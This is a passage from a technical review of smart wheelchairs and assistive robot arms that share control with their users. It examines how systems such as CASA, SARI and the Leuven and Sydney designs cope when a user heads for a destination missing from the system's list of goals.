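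The chair also slows as the user's push departs from the planned path, and it stops when the two are at right angles. By these formulas, the chair might not move for a user who wanted to turn towards a noticeboard beside the door frame. The user might have to reverse out of range first, which Carlson and Demiris allow at any time.

A smart wheelchair can also fill its list of goals from a camera. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards BCI-actuated smart wheelchair system*, built a chair for people who steer by brain signals. Its software recognizes ten kinds of object: chairs, sofas, beds, desks, people, bottles, cups, electric switches, and open and closed doors. The screen numbers the objects in view, and boxes with the same numbers flash in random order. The user concentrates on one box, and the software detects the brain's response when it flashes. The user confirms the choice by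 clenching their jaw, and the chair drives to the object by itself.

This design needs no goal inference because the user picks the target. The target must be one of the ten kinds, but Tang and colleagues expected that users would sometimes want something else, so they added a second mode with six direct commands for driving forwards or backwards, sliding left or right, and turning left or right. A user who wants to go to a window can select these commands one after another, which is slow but works for any place the chair can physically reach.

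Each kind of object also has an assumed purpose. The chair stops 80 centimetres from a sofa, on the assumption that the user wants to talk to someone sitting there. A user who wants to move onto the sofa ends up in the wrong place, even though the sofa is a listed object.

Tang and colleagues contrast their camera with the methods of earlier brain-controlled chairs. Rebsamen's group fixed the positions of the bed, the television and the desk in advance, so someone would have to update the list whenever the furniture moved. Zhang's group mounted two webcams on the wall to locate the targets. Iturrate's group offered the user a grid of points on the floor around the chair instead of named places. This needs no list of objects, but the user may have to choose several points in a row to reach one place.

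The CoNav Chair has no list of goals because the user sets the destination on a map. The user can then adjust the route with a joystick. Xu and colleagues give the joystick more weight the more often the user moves it, but the planned route still leads to the destination on the map. A user who changes their mind about where to go has to keep steering against that route or set a new destination.

### Where the participants had to go

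However the list was made, a trial can show how a chair handles a destination missing from it only if someone tries to go there. Carlson and Demiris came close to testing this in 2008, in *Human-Wheelchair Collaboration Through Prediction of Intention and Adaptive Assistance*. They put their chair in an office with two doorways and designed the software for a driver who might want either door or neither, but they asked all the participants to drive through the same door. The following table lists the destinations in this and the other trials.

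| Trial | Possible destinations | Drivers | Where they had to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taha and colleagues, real chair | Six rooms or open spaces | 1 | Two of the six |
| Derry and Argall, simulated lab | Two doorways, two desks | 5 | A goal from the list, in each of 12 trials |
| Carlson and Demiris, 2008 | Two doorways | 17 | Through one of the doorways |
| Carlson and Demiris, later circuit | Three doorways | 22 | Through all three |
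| Tang and colleagues | Ten kinds of object | 7 | A set series of listed objects |
| Xu and colleagues | Points on a map | 21 | One end point, about 25 metres away |

None of these trials deliberately sent a driver to an off-list destination. Ghorbel, Pineau and colleagues also used a POMDP in *A decision-theoretic approach for the collaborative control of a smart wheelchair* (2018). Their model allows for uncertainty about the user's intent, the command and the surroundings. In tests with eight users, they found that sharing control made their chair easier to use and more efficient. An average improvement like this would not show how a chair behaves when the destination is not on its list.

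Researchers told drivers where to go because that was the easiest way to check whether the chair had guessed correctly. Most of the trials were also mainly about safety. On the three-door circuit, where the narrowest doorway left 10 centimetres of total clearance, 76 percent of the able-bodied drivers hit something without assistance. With assistance there was one collision, which Carlson and Demiris traced to a broken wheel bearing. In the CoNav trial, drivers had 18 collisions with shared control, 27 when they steered by themselves and 158 when the chair drove alone. Drivers going to a listed destination would still get these safety benefits if the list were incomplete, but a user whom the chair is steering towards the wrong door would not.

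Two of the trials exposed weaknesses that matter for missing destinations. Derry and Argall calculated the shortest route to each of their four goals and compared the driver's steering with the first stretch of each route. Their estimate was often right, but poor when people did not take the shortest route. A driver can look as if they want another goal even when their own is on the list, so an unusual path is weak evidence that a destination is missing.

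In Tang and colleagues' trial, the software made eight errors of perception in 70 runs. In most of them it failed to spot all the bottles on a distant desk, and in two it lost track of a person who walked out of view. A bottle that the camera misses is as unavailable to the user, until it is detected, as an object the software was never trained to recognize. The participants used the direct commands to reverse and to turn between targets, so the trial showed that people could operate these commands, but not how well they could use them to reach an unlisted object.

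Deliberately testing a missing destination would have needed little extra equipment. In the office with two doorways, the researchers could have asked some of the 17 drivers to stop at a shelf next to a door, once with assistance and once without. The differences in time, distance and joystick effort would have shown how much the missing destination hindered the drivers. The test would also have checked the threshold of 0.2, which Carlson and Demiris had chosen to prevent false detections.

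The closest thing to such a test is an anecdote from the later circuit. One of the 22 drivers was a woman with a chronic pain condition and arthritis who uses a manual wheelchair every day and a powered one for longer outings. Besides driving the timed laps, she assessed the chair as a user. She liked that it helped with the steering but still let her get close to things, and she managed to fetch a drink from the water cooler, although the chair's list contained three doorways and no water cooler. Carlson and Demiris did not measure that trip, so it is unclear whether the chair ever pulled her towards a door.

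## An experiment with a goal the robot did not know

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu, Brown and Dragan, 2021) reports a test on a simulated robot arm in which the user's goal was missing from the robot's list. The wheelchair trials had no such test. Their method, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), estimates how well each listed goal explains the user's input. If no goal explains it well, the robot returns control to the user and can learn the new goal afterwards.

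### One listed task and two unlisted ones

The arm was a virtual copy of the JACO, which has seven joints and attaches to a wheelchair. The pandemic ruled out an in-person study, so the 11 participants steered the arm on a screen, using six keys to move its hand and two to rotate it. All were aged 20 to 30, and most had a technical background.

The robot's list contained a green goal and a purple goal. Participants moved the arm to the green goal, and later to a red goal that was missing from the list. They also poured out a cup, with both the location and the pouring motion new to the robot. Participants watched an example movement before each task, so the researchers knew what each person was trying to do.

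Each participant worked under all three conditions (no assistance, standard blending and CASA), in an order that varied from person to person. Standard blending helped move the arm towards the most probable goal and took a larger share of control as the arm got closer to it. The researchers measured effort by the number of key presses and error by how far the arm strayed from the model movement.

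With the green goal, CASA reduced effort (p < 0.0001) and error (p = 0.0013) compared with no assistance, and did about as well as standard blending. Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good.

In the two unlisted tasks, the type of assistance also had a significant effect on effort (F(2,62) = 11.83, p < 0.0001) and on error (F(2,62) = 6.12, p = 0.0038), where F compares the variation between methods with the variation within them. CASA required less effort than standard blending (p = 0.0005) and produced less error (p = 0.005) because it left the steering to the user. It therefore performed almost the same as no assistance.

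Standard blending produced the smoothest movements in the pouring task, apparently because it forced people to a wrong goal and kept them from pouring. Measuring only smoothness in a wheelchair trial could make the same failure look like good performance.

Zurek and colleagues report no direct comparison of standard blending with no assistance, but a study with a real robot arm does. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people to grasp an object that stood behind two others, and gave the robot a list with only the two in front. People did significantly worse with this assistance than when they steered alone. They rated their frustration at 5.3 out of 7, against 1.6 without help, and nobody preferred the assistance. The robot switched back and forth between the two wrong objects, and one participant thought it was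 stuck in an infinite loop. Participants could overcome the assistance only because the researchers had capped the robot's share of control at 0.8. The researchers had designed the task to be easy by hand and hard for the assistance, so the results show how bad the problem can get rather than its usual severity.

That robot scored each object separately on closeness and agreement with the user's push, and the scores did not have to add up to one. Both listed objects still scored high because the target stood between them and close to both. Such separate scores, which Carlson and Demiris also used in their wheelchair, give little protection when the off-list destination is next to a listed one.

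### How fast the belief went to one

Zurek and colleagues also calculated what a robot would infer from an ideal movement straight to the red goal. The robot's belief in one of the two listed goals quickly rose to 1. If that belief had determined the split of control, the user's share would have fallen to 0. CASA's estimates stayed low for both goals and would have left the user in full control throughout.

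This analysis covered a single movement, and no participant used a belief-based version. The researchers had chosen distance-based blending as the stronger competitor because any rule based on belief would help towards the wrong goal in the same way. The participants therefore struggled against the milder of the two designs.

### Estimating whether any goal fits

Most systems fix $\beta$, the steering precision they expect of the user, in advance. CASA instead estimates it from the user's input, separately for each goal $g$:

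$$\hat\beta_g = \frac{t\,k}{2\left[\,C_g(\text{so far}) + C_g(\text{best finish}) - C_g(\text{best from start})\,\right]}$$

Here $t$ is the number of time steps so far, and $k$ is the number of separate quantities in each command, which would be two for a wheelchair (forward speed and turning speed). $C_g$ is the cost of a movement, such as the distance travelled, for someone whose goal is $g$. The bracket adds the cost of the movement so far to the cost of the best way to finish it, and subtracts the cost of the best movement from the start. The result is the user's excess cost if $g$ is their goal. Even a careful user adds a little excess cost at every step, so the formula compares the excess with the time that has passed.

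If the user has wasted little, $\hat\beta_g$ is high and $g$ explains the input well. In their experiments, Zurek and colleagues added a small constant to the bracket, which also keeps the estimate finite when the user wastes nothing. The estimate for the most likely goal, $\hat\beta$, then sets the user's control authority:

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{1}{\hat\beta}\right)$$

An estimate of 5 gives the user an authority of 0.2, and an estimate of 1 or less gives them full control. If the estimates for all goals are below a threshold, the robot concludes that the user's goal is missing from its list.

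CASA still uses the belief to pick the most likely goal, but how much it helps depends on $\hat\beta$. Unlike the belief, $\hat\beta$ can be low for all the goals at once.

This use of $\beta$ comes from *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), in which a drone had to fly around a walking person. The drone predicted her path from the goal she seemed to be walking to. Such predictions fail if her goal is missing from the drone's model, or if she steps around a coffee spill the drone has not detected. The drone therefore tracked the probabilities of about ten values of $\beta$. When her movements fitted the model badly, the low values became more probable and the predicted paths spread out, so the drone kept further away.

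Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied the idea to people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. For example, someone might push the arm away from their body when the robot's hypotheses cover only the arm's height above the table. If the robot assumes that one of those hypotheses is right, it will learn something false about height. The researchers pointed out that even methods that track uncertainty estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is. The general problem is called hypothesis-space misspecification, and a destination missing from a wheelchair's list is one case of it.

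An extended version of that work included a test with 12 people and a real robot arm. When people corrected something the robot had no concept of, estimating $\beta$ significantly improved the robot's resulting behavior (p = 0.001). When the robot did have the concept, the estimate made no significant difference.

### The same drive in metres and in centimetres

The CASA estimate depends on the units of cost. The following calculation applies it to the window example. The window is two metres from the chair, and the door is six metres away, 20 degrees to the right of the window. The cost is the distance driven, and the user drives straight to the window without help.

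When the user arrives, they have driven 2 metres and are 4.18 metres from the door. The direct route to the door was 6 metres, so the excess is only 0.18 metres. At half a metre per second, with two updates a second as in CASA, the drive takes eight steps. The estimate for the door is then

$$\hat\beta = \frac{8 \times 2}{2 \times 0.177} \approx 45$$

and the user's control authority is about 0.02. If the software measures the same drive in centimetres, the excess is 17.7, the estimate is 0.45 and the user has full control.

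Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues state in the extended version, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), that the absolute value of $\beta$ "does not have a universal meaning". They make the values comparable by scaling all their cost functions to the same size, and they suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated examples. A wheelchair's software would need a similar step, especially if it used distance as the cost for one goal and a learned formula for another.

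Designers can also set the threshold from real data. In the 2018 study, Bobu and colleagues told 12 people which feature of the arm's movement to correct, so they knew which corrections the robot should be able to explain. They then fitted one distribution of $\beta$ to the explainable corrections and another to the rest. For a wheelchair, the equivalent data would be drives to listed places and drives elsewhere, preferably by the person who will use the chair. *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* proposes a profile of each driver's joystick input, including its range, its bias and how quickly it changes. A driver's abilities can change, so the software would have to repeat the calibration.

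### Adding "none of these" to the list

A simpler fix is to add a "none of these" entry, which treats every direction of push as equally likely. This restores the term that the closed-world assumption drops from Bayes' rule. The figures below are calculations, not experimental results.

The window example scored a push with $e^{5 \cos d}$, where $d$ is the angle between the push and the direction of the goal. To compare a listed goal with "none of these", the software has to normalize this score, so that the probabilities of all possible directions add up to one. The comparison between door and desk did not need this step, because the same factor applied to both and cancelled out. Averaged over all directions, $e^{5 \cos d}$ is 27.2, so

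$$\frac{P(u \mid g)}{P(u \mid \text{none of these})} = \frac{e^{5\cos d}}{27.2}$$

This ratio is below one only when the push is more than about 49 degrees away from the goal. The user steering for the window pushes 20 degrees away from the door, so each push favors the door over "none of these" by a factor of 4. If the door, the desk and "none of these" start with equal belief, three pushes raise the door to 97 percent and lower "none of these" to 1.5 percent. A higher starting belief in "none of these" only delays this. Even if it starts at 90 percent, the door overtakes it on the third push.

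The door and the desk are 70 degrees apart, so any push between them is within 35 degrees of one or the other. "None of these" therefore loses for any destination between them. The angle to the door widens as the chair moves forward, but the user would have to drive 3.8 metres in a straight line before it passed 49 degrees, and the window is 2 metres away.

The result is different for a precise driver. With a constant of 50 instead of 5, the typical error is about 8 degrees instead of 25, and the limit falls from 49 degrees to about 20. Each push toward the window is then just past the limit and multiplies the odds of "none of these" over the door by 1.15. If both start out equally likely, the probability of "none of these" reaches 61 percent after three pushes and 99 percent after thirty, which take one second at 30 updates a second.

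An off-list destination is therefore harder to detect when the driver is imprecise. The software has to tolerate large errors to help this driver reach the listed places, so a push towards somewhere else looks like a poor push towards a listed place. Using the higher constant for everyone would not solve this, because a driver with an unsteady hand who wanted the door would often push 25 degrees to one side of it. Each such push would count six to one in favor of "none of these".

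### When an unsteady hand looks like a new goal

Zurek and colleagues concede that CASA, too, might mistake a user with a known goal but very noisy input for someone with a new goal. They also say that their experiment, in which participants used a keyboard in a simulator, does not reproduce the difficulty of steering a real arm with a joystick.

This confusion could be serious for a wheelchair. Suppose a second driver wants the door but weaves 25 degrees to either side of the direct line. After driving two metres, this driver is 1.81 metres closer to the door and has wasted 19 centimetres. The driver who went straight to the window wasted 18 centimetres. CASA's formula would treat the two almost identically, so no threshold could give help to the driver who weaves and full control to the driver going to the window.

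These two drivers could be distinguished by the direction of their errors. The one who wants the window always steers to the left of the door, while the other strays equally to both sides. The excess cost does not reflect this difference. Software that used the direction of errors would also have to account for whether the driver's hand tends to pull to one side, which a joystick profile could show.

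Bobu and colleagues describe two further limits in the 2020 paper. When a robot has more hypotheses, one of them is more likely to explain any given input, so a missing hypothesis is harder to notice. More varied input helps, but a single trip across a room provides little of it. Their method also cannot distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people act. For example, if a user takes a wide route to avoid a thick carpet, a smart wheelchair could mistake the detour for a sign that the destination is not on its list.

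Noise causes trouble even when the new goal is on the list. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a test in which a monkey steered through a brain implant, and the target jumped to another of the possible goals partway through the movement. The monkey reached the target in 79.7 percent of trials with direct control and in 67.4 percent with assistance. The assistance had to distinguish changes of mind from noise in the signal. *Adaptor* (2026), which trains on deliberately varied examples to cope with different operators, still makes mistakes when someone, such as an untrained novice, steers very differently from the people who demonstrated the tasks.

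### Learning the missing goal

Once CASA has detected a missing goal, the user can teach that goal to the robot. Participants demonstrated each unlisted task five times. The robot used these demonstrations to learn a cost function by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person is trying to minimize from examples of their behavior. The robot then added the new task to its list.

The learned assistance helped most with pouring, the harder task, where it reduced effort compared with no assistance (F(1,41) = 53.60, p < 0.0001) and made the movement smoother (p = 0.0054). For the red goal, it reduced effort but not error. In both tasks, participants gave low ratings for understanding and usefulness to every method except CASA after learning. Returning control had kept participants from having to work against the robot, but they did not find it helpful.

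Five demonstrations may be worthwhile for a place the user visits every day, but not for one they rarely visit. A wheelchair might need fewer for a simple destination, because it could save the position where the user stopped. A camera that recognizes objects could add some goals without any demonstration.

*SARI* (Shared Autonomy across Repeated Interaction; Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) learns from ordinary use, without a separate teaching phase. One neural network summarizes what the user has done so far in the current movement. A second predicts the user's next command from similar past movements, and the robot uses this prediction to assist. A third is trained to distinguish recorded movements from artificially distorted ones, and the more familiar it rates the current movement, the larger the robot's share of control.

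SARI has no list of goals, but it can help only with movements similar to those it has recorded. In a test with ten people and a real robot arm, the researchers retrained it after every three attempts at a new task. After training on six attempts at opening a drawer, it significantly reduced the time people spent steering. It could still help with its earlier tasks. With simulated users, its accuracy stayed about the same as the number of goals grew to 20, but fell as the number of skills, such as pushing a bowl or stabbing a piece of fruit, grew to eight.

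### CASA in another laboratory

Jonnavittula and colleagues also compared SARI with CASA. Ten other people used a real robot arm to drop a lemon into a pan, pour in soup and stir. They tried pouring when the robot had learned only to drop the lemon, and stirring when it had learned only to drop and pour. The researchers capped the robot's share of control at 0.6.

CASA should have returned control to the user in these unfamiliar tasks. Instead, its average share of control was close to the cap, and people took longer than without assistance. SARI's share was much lower (p < 0.001), and nine of the ten participants preferred SARI overall.

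This result weakens the case for CASA, but it comes from the team that developed SARI, using its own implementation of the rival method. The tasks also overlapped, since dropping a lemon and pouring soup both begin by picking something up and carrying it to the same pan, so much of the new task matched the known one. The scale of the learned cost functions may also have contributed, although the team did not test this. Still, CASA's success in a simulator did not guarantee success with another robot and other tasks.

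SARI can also mistake a new goal for an old one, and Jonnavittula and colleagues calculated how far off course this could take the user. They assumed that the user and the robot each push towards their own goal, harder when it is further away. If the robot is fully convinced of the old goal $g$ while the user wants the new goal $g^*$, the final error is at most

$$\beta_{\max} \, |g^* - g|$$

where $\beta_{\max}$ is the largest share of control the robot can take, and not the $\beta$ of the likelihood formula. In the window example, the door and the window are 4.2 metres apart. A robot share of 0.8 could leave the chair 3.3 metres from the window, at the point where the two pushes balance. Capping the share at 0.4 would halve that distance, but the user would also get less help on trips to the door.

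When the robot is not fully confident, the error is largest for a new goal close to an old one, because SARI recognizes more distant goals as new. The error also grows if the user's past movements were erratic, because the robot then treats a wider range of input as familiar. This agrees with the "none of these" calculation, in which an imprecise driver's new destination was also harder to detect. In simulations, the errors were close to the calculated limit when the robot was unsure and below it when the robot was confident. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) likewise predicted that noisy input and closely spaced goals would make hindsight optimization fail, and used both to search for such failures.

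### Returning control to someone who cannot drive alone

Full control was harmless for CASA's participants, who at worst missed a target on a screen. An adult's powered wheelchair weighs about 150 kilograms, according to *Development of a New Negative Obstacle Sensor for Augmented Electric Wheelchair*, and a driving error can make it collide with something, fall down a staircase or tip off a kerb. The survey cited in *Development of a New Intelligent Joystick for People with Reduced Mobility* found that 10 percent of patients could not use a standard powered chair in their daily activities. *Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility* recommends shared control, with an alternative to the joystick, for people who lack the cognitive or physical ability to steer through a changing environment. Returning full control to such users would leave them with the equivalent of a standard powered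 chair, which they cannot use.

The chair could stop steering towards a listed goal but continue to avoid obstacles. Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues (2021) tested a collision-avoidance module on a commercial wheelchair in *SWADAPT1*. People with neurological disorders drove three increasingly difficult circuits with and without the module, and the researchers counted collisions. All the participants already drove powered chairs, so the trial could not show whether the module would be enough for someone who cannot drive one. Obstacle avoidance would also not help the user line up with an unlisted desk.

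A person who steers by occasional commands may need the chair to do most of the driving. For them, it might be safer if the chair stopped and asked. Bobu and colleagues suggest this for robots that work jointly with a person, but the user must be able to answer. For some assistive robots, they suggest that the robot ignore input it cannot explain and carry on with the task. On a wheelchair, that would be the worst response to an off-list destination, because the chair would continue to the door when it had evidence that the user wanted to go somewhere else.

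The user could also decide when to take control. *Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility* warns that switching modes by hand is tiring and mentally demanding, but that fixed rules for switching may not suit the individual. CASA's threshold is one such rule. *GUIDER* (2026) discusses CASA among systems that mostly tie their estimate of the user's intent to one way of sharing control. If the two were separate, the chair could respond to the same low-confidence estimate by giving one user full control, but by stopping to ask another user for input.

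Learning also depends on what the user can do alone, because CASA and SARI learn a new task from someone who completes it. A user who cannot safely reach the window cannot demonstrate the trip. A carer could drive the chair there the first few times, since SARI can start from another person's demonstrations, as it did with an expert's in the kitchen tests. But the assistance would then copy the carer's driving instead of the user's.

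Jonnavittula and colleagues ran a one-hour pilot in which a disabled person who operates robot arms every day steered the team's arm over the internet. SARI reduced the share of time the participant had to steer and rarely worked against them. But the participant did only the lemon and soup tasks, both of which the robot already knew.

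## Wheelchairs that infer only the next few metres

A wheelchair can help a user reach an unlisted destination by inferring only their local intention, meaning the path they want to follow or the point they want to reach within the next few metres. On the way to an unlisted window, the user might drive straight on, bear right and go round a table, just as they might on the way to a listed door. A chair that recognizes each of these movements in turn can help with the whole trip without representing where it ends.

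In some places, inferring only the next few metres is almost unavoidable. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) gives the example of a wheelchair in a crowd, where so much is moving that the software cannot work out the chair's position on a map. A user who wants to cross the room cannot mark the far side as the goal and can only indicate directions along the way, so the goal becomes clear one decision at a time.

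### From end poses to local paths

A group at KU Leuven in Belgium developed the idea of local intentions in stages. Most assisted wheelchairs at the time used hard-coded rules to switch between separate modes, such as "avoid obstacles" and "drive through door". In *A Model-based, Probabilistic Framework for Plan Recognition in Shared Wheelchair Control*, Demeester, Nuttin and colleagues (2003) proposed that the chair should estimate what the user wants before helping. They described an intention by its end pose, the position and orientation in which the user wants to finish.

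*Bayesian Estimation of Wheelchair Driver Intents* (2006) treats an intention as a path that the driver is trying to follow, because an end pose alone does not specify the route. If the user is heading for the far side of a table, a chair with the right destination can still work against them by going round the wrong side. The method also tracks how uncertain its estimate is, because help that does not match the user's plan can confuse or irritate them.

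The last stage was to shorten the paths. In Alexander Hüntemann's 2011 thesis, *Probabilistic Human-Robot Navigation*, the candidates are local trajectories that avoid collisions and stay within the chair's limits on speed and turning. The version that Hüntemann, Demeester and colleagues published in 2013 generates 144 collision-free paths from the chair's current position and infers which one the user means, without considering what lies beyond the end of each path.

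### Carrying belief over to new paths

Fixed goals are convenient, as an earlier Leuven experiment shows. In *Augmenting information from Brain-Computer Interfaces through Bayesian plan recognition* (Demeester, Hüntemann and colleagues, 2009), a person used brain signals to steer a simulated wheelchair to goals chosen from 24 known positions. Each left or right command turned the chair about six degrees, and each forward command moved it 20 centimetres.

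Each candidate plan in that experiment was a straight line from the chair to one of the 24 goals. When the chair moved, the line to goal 7, for example, changed but still led there, so the software gave the new line all the old line's probability. The estimate was fairly good when the chair was near the goal. From further away, the software at least favored the right goal or some of its neighbors.

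Local paths have no such anchor. All 144 start at the chair, so when the chair moves, the software has to replace the whole set. Path 37 in the new set may bend left where path 37 in the old set went straight. The software needs a rule for how much each old path supports each new one, which the Leuven group calls the plan process function. With a memory of one step, the update is

$$b_t(i) \;\propto\; P(u_t \mid i) \sum_{j} T(i \mid j)\; b_{t-1}(j)$$

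Here $j$ runs over the old paths, $i$ is one of the new ones, and $b$ is the belief. $T(i \mid j)$ is the plan process function, the probability that a user who had been following path $j$ is now following path $i$. $P(u_t \mid i)$ is the likelihood of the joystick input given path $i$. With fixed goals, $T$ is one for the path to the same goal and zero for every other path, so the sum has only one nonzero term and all earlier evidence is kept.

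The leak limits how confident the chair can become. Suppose a chair distinguishes only left-hand paths from right-hand paths, and a push to the left is three times as likely if the user means a left-hand path. With fixed goals, three such pushes raise the belief that the user means a left-hand path from 50 percent to 75, 90 and then 96, and further pushes bring it arbitrarily close to 100. Now suppose that the chair replaces its paths once between pushes, and that each time 10 percent of the belief on each side passes to the other. The same three pushes then give 75, 88 and 92 percent, and further pushes never raise the belief above 95.

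The leak also helps the chair adjust faster when the user changes direction. From 95 percent, one push to the right lowers the belief in the left-hand paths to 67 percent, and a second lowers it to 37 percent. With fixed goals, a user who had pushed left ten times would need ten pushes to the right to get back to even odds. Jain and Argall deliberately built a similar leak into their robot arm, but a chair with local paths loses old evidence even if its designers don't intend it to.

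Hüntemann's thesis links old plans to new ones through a distance likelihood, which depends on how far a plan lies from the trajectory the chair drove. This measure makes sense only while the user does all the steering, because any steering help from the chair would also shape the trajectory.

### A model of one driver

The likelihood $P(u_t \mid i)$ comes from a user model, which gives the probability of each input from a driver trying to follow a given path. In the brain-signal experiment, the researchers wrote this model by hand. They assumed the person would first turn the shorter way towards the goal and then drive forward. The probability of a turn command depended on the angle between the chair's heading and the goal, at the current step and the one before. The probability of a forward command also fell as the chair neared the goal.

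Such a model can be badly wrong for a particular person. In *Bayesian plan recognition and shared control under uncertainty*, Hüntemann, Demeester and colleagues (2007) took the case of a user who cannot steer left. A standard model predicts that someone who wants to go left will push left, so every forward push counts as evidence against the left-hand paths. A model of this user predicts no left pushes, whatever the user wants, so their absence no longer counts against those paths. But a forward push then fits several paths almost equally well, so the chair can infer less from it.

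The thesis adds a way to learn the model from recorded driving. It uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts an output from similar past examples and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. Where the driver has supplied few examples, the predicted range of inputs is wide, so a single push shifts the belief only slightly.

Hüntemann and colleagues tested the 2013 version with one driver, a 19-year-old woman with spastic quadriplegia, which causes stiffness and poor control in all four limbs. They fitted the user model to about nine minutes of her driving and tested it on about five more. A therapist could collect that much data in a single appointment. Driving also varies with temporary effects such as fatigue, according to the 2007 paper, so five minutes of one person's driving is weak evidence of how well the model would work when such effects are stronger.

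The chair gave her no assistance during the test, so the result applies only to recognition. This matters because people steer differently when the chair is steering too. In the window example, the user who wanted to go to +10 degrees had to push at −70 degrees to cancel the chair's pull towards the door. Unassisted driving contains no such pushes, so a user model fitted to it might classify one as an attempt to turn sharply left.

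### When the driver and the chair disagree

The thesis describes three ways to share control, each giving the chair more control than the last. The first two are standard collision avoidance and obstacle avoidance. The third, maximum a posteriori shared control, follows the plan it assigns the highest probability. With this help, the user who could not steer left could reach goals on the left.

The third method is the local version of always helping towards the most probable goal, and it can be just as wrong. Hüntemann concluded from the same experiment that the user and the chair need to communicate in both directions when they disagree. Even with short paths in place of destinations, the joystick was not enough for this driver to communicate with the chair, because the driver could not push it left to object.

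*Robot Trajectron V2*, from another Leuven group, criticizes a simpler remedy used in some earlier systems, including one from the wheelchair project. In these systems, the chair returns control to the user if the user's command differs from its own by more than a set threshold. The paper argues that a spasm can also cause a large difference, so the difference does not prove that the user meant the command, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the threshold. Its own method predicts a range of likely movements from the user's past behavior and combines them with the current input. The group developed this method for a virtual robot, in a workspace that again contains a set of potential goals.

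### A grid instead of a list

Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney, where Taha and colleagues had built the chair with six destinations, later worked on local intentions as well. *Local driving assistance from demonstration for mobility aids* (2017) introduced the approach, and Poon, Cui and colleagues extended and tested it in *Learning from Demonstration for Locally Assistive Mobility Aids* (2019). Their chair uses a joystick and a laser scanner that covers the 180 degrees in front, and it needs no map.

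The software lays a grid over the area extending two and a half metres ahead of the chair's centre and two and a half metres to each side. The grid has 5,000 square cells, each five centimetres on a side. The software defines the user's intention as the cell where the current stretch of driving is most likely to end.

To learn where such stretches end, Poon and colleagues recorded an able-bodied expert driving a simulated wheelchair through a simulated 20 by 10 metre home, then cut the recording into short paths. A path ended when the chair left the window around the path's starting point, went out of sight of that point, turned 90 degrees or more, or stopped, as marked by a change in the forward joystick signal.

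Each cell has its own small classifier, a radial basis function network, which gives a high score to inputs that resemble its training examples and a score near zero to everything else. Its inputs are the joystick position and one laser reading, the distance to the nearest obstacle in the cell's direction. Poon and colleagues used one reading because a model trained on whole laser scans would fit the demonstration home too closely. The software divides each cell's score by the sum of all the scores and picks the cell with the highest result.

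A planner then draws a path to that cell. It starts from the average shape of the expert's paths to similar end points, stretches that shape to fit, and bends it away from obstacles. Inference and planning together take about half a second.

### Who steers, and when the chair replans

Poon and colleagues do not blend the user's command with the planner's. They point out that a weighted sum of two safe commands can be unsafe. If an obstacle is straight ahead and the user steers left around it while the planner steers right, the average of the two commands can drive the wheelchair into it. *Robot Trajectron V2* raises the same objection to blending.

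In the Sydney chair, the software therefore always chooses the direction and uses the joystick only as a suggestion. In terms of the blending formula, the user has zero control authority over the path. They still control the speed, because the chair goes faster the further they push the joystick, and they can always refuse to move along the path by letting go, which stops the chair.

While the chair follows a path, a second model checks whether the user still agrees with it. This model estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the current push fits the point on the path 0.8 metres ahead. If the estimate falls below 0.9, the chair drops the rest of the path and infers a new intention.

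Like CASA's estimate of fit, this compliance score can be low even when no other candidate is better. When the score is low, the Sydney chair chooses another cell from the same grid, whereas CASA returns control to the user.

### The trials in Sydney

Ten able-bodied people drove a simulated 21-by-37-metre course that was very different from the training home. The software reduced the drivers' joystick input to five directions to imitate users who can give only a rough direction. Everyone drove first without assistance and then with it, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

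The driver of the real chair was a 63-year-old woman with back injuries who walked with two canes and was considering a powered wheelchair. After ten minutes of practice, she drove a route through doorways, narrow corridors and open areas on a college campus she already knew.

| Measure | Simulator, alone | Simulator, assisted | Real chair, alone | Real chair, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 166 | 146 | 566 | 252 |
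| Distance (metres) | 96 | 97 | 238 | 220 |
| Collisions, in total | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Steering entropy | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

With assistance, the woman's time fell by more than half. Without it, she scraped along walls and had to stop several times to recover. She also drove more slowly on clear stretches, at 0.6 metres a second compared with 0.85 with assistance. At those speeds the two distances would take about 400 and 260 seconds, so somewhat more than half of the saving came from avoiding scrapes and stops. Touching a wall did not slow anyone down in the simulator, which helps explain why assistance saved less time there.

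Steering entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a driver's steering is from one moment to the next, barely changed with assistance. The chair made better use of the users' steering without making it steadier.

The woman said she felt more confident knowing that the chair buffered her inputs. She also had the impression that it was "pulling" towards empty spaces, most noticeably where there was little room. This is probably because the expert had instructions to keep a safe distance from walls and obstacles, and the planner penalizes cells near them. The pull suits someone who wants to get down a corridor, but it might work against a user who wants to stop close to a noticeboard on the corridor wall.

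Her steering also often departed from the predicted paths. Poon and colleagues measured how much of each path the user's later pushes agreed with before the compliance score first dropped below the threshold. The average was 64 percent in the simulator and 56 percent on the real chair, with a wide spread in both. The chair could drop a path at any moment and plan another, so these figures do not mean that it was wrong nearly half the time. Poon and colleagues say, following an idea from the Leuven group's 2007 work, that a path has to be right only until the next one is available.

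### Predicting trips to places the software did not know

Another of Poon and colleagues' tests is more directly relevant to missing destinations because the software had no list of destinations and the building was new to it. The test used 10,948 samples of driving from an earlier study in which several able-bodied people drove the Sydney chair freely to various distant destinations. For each sample, the software predicted a path, and the researchers measured how far each point on it was from the route the driver had taken.

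The average distance was 6.8 centimetres, over nearly 133,000 points. The model had learned from one person in a simulated home, yet its predictions stayed close to other people's routes through a real building. None of the wheelchair trials described so far put a system with a fixed list of goals through a comparable test.

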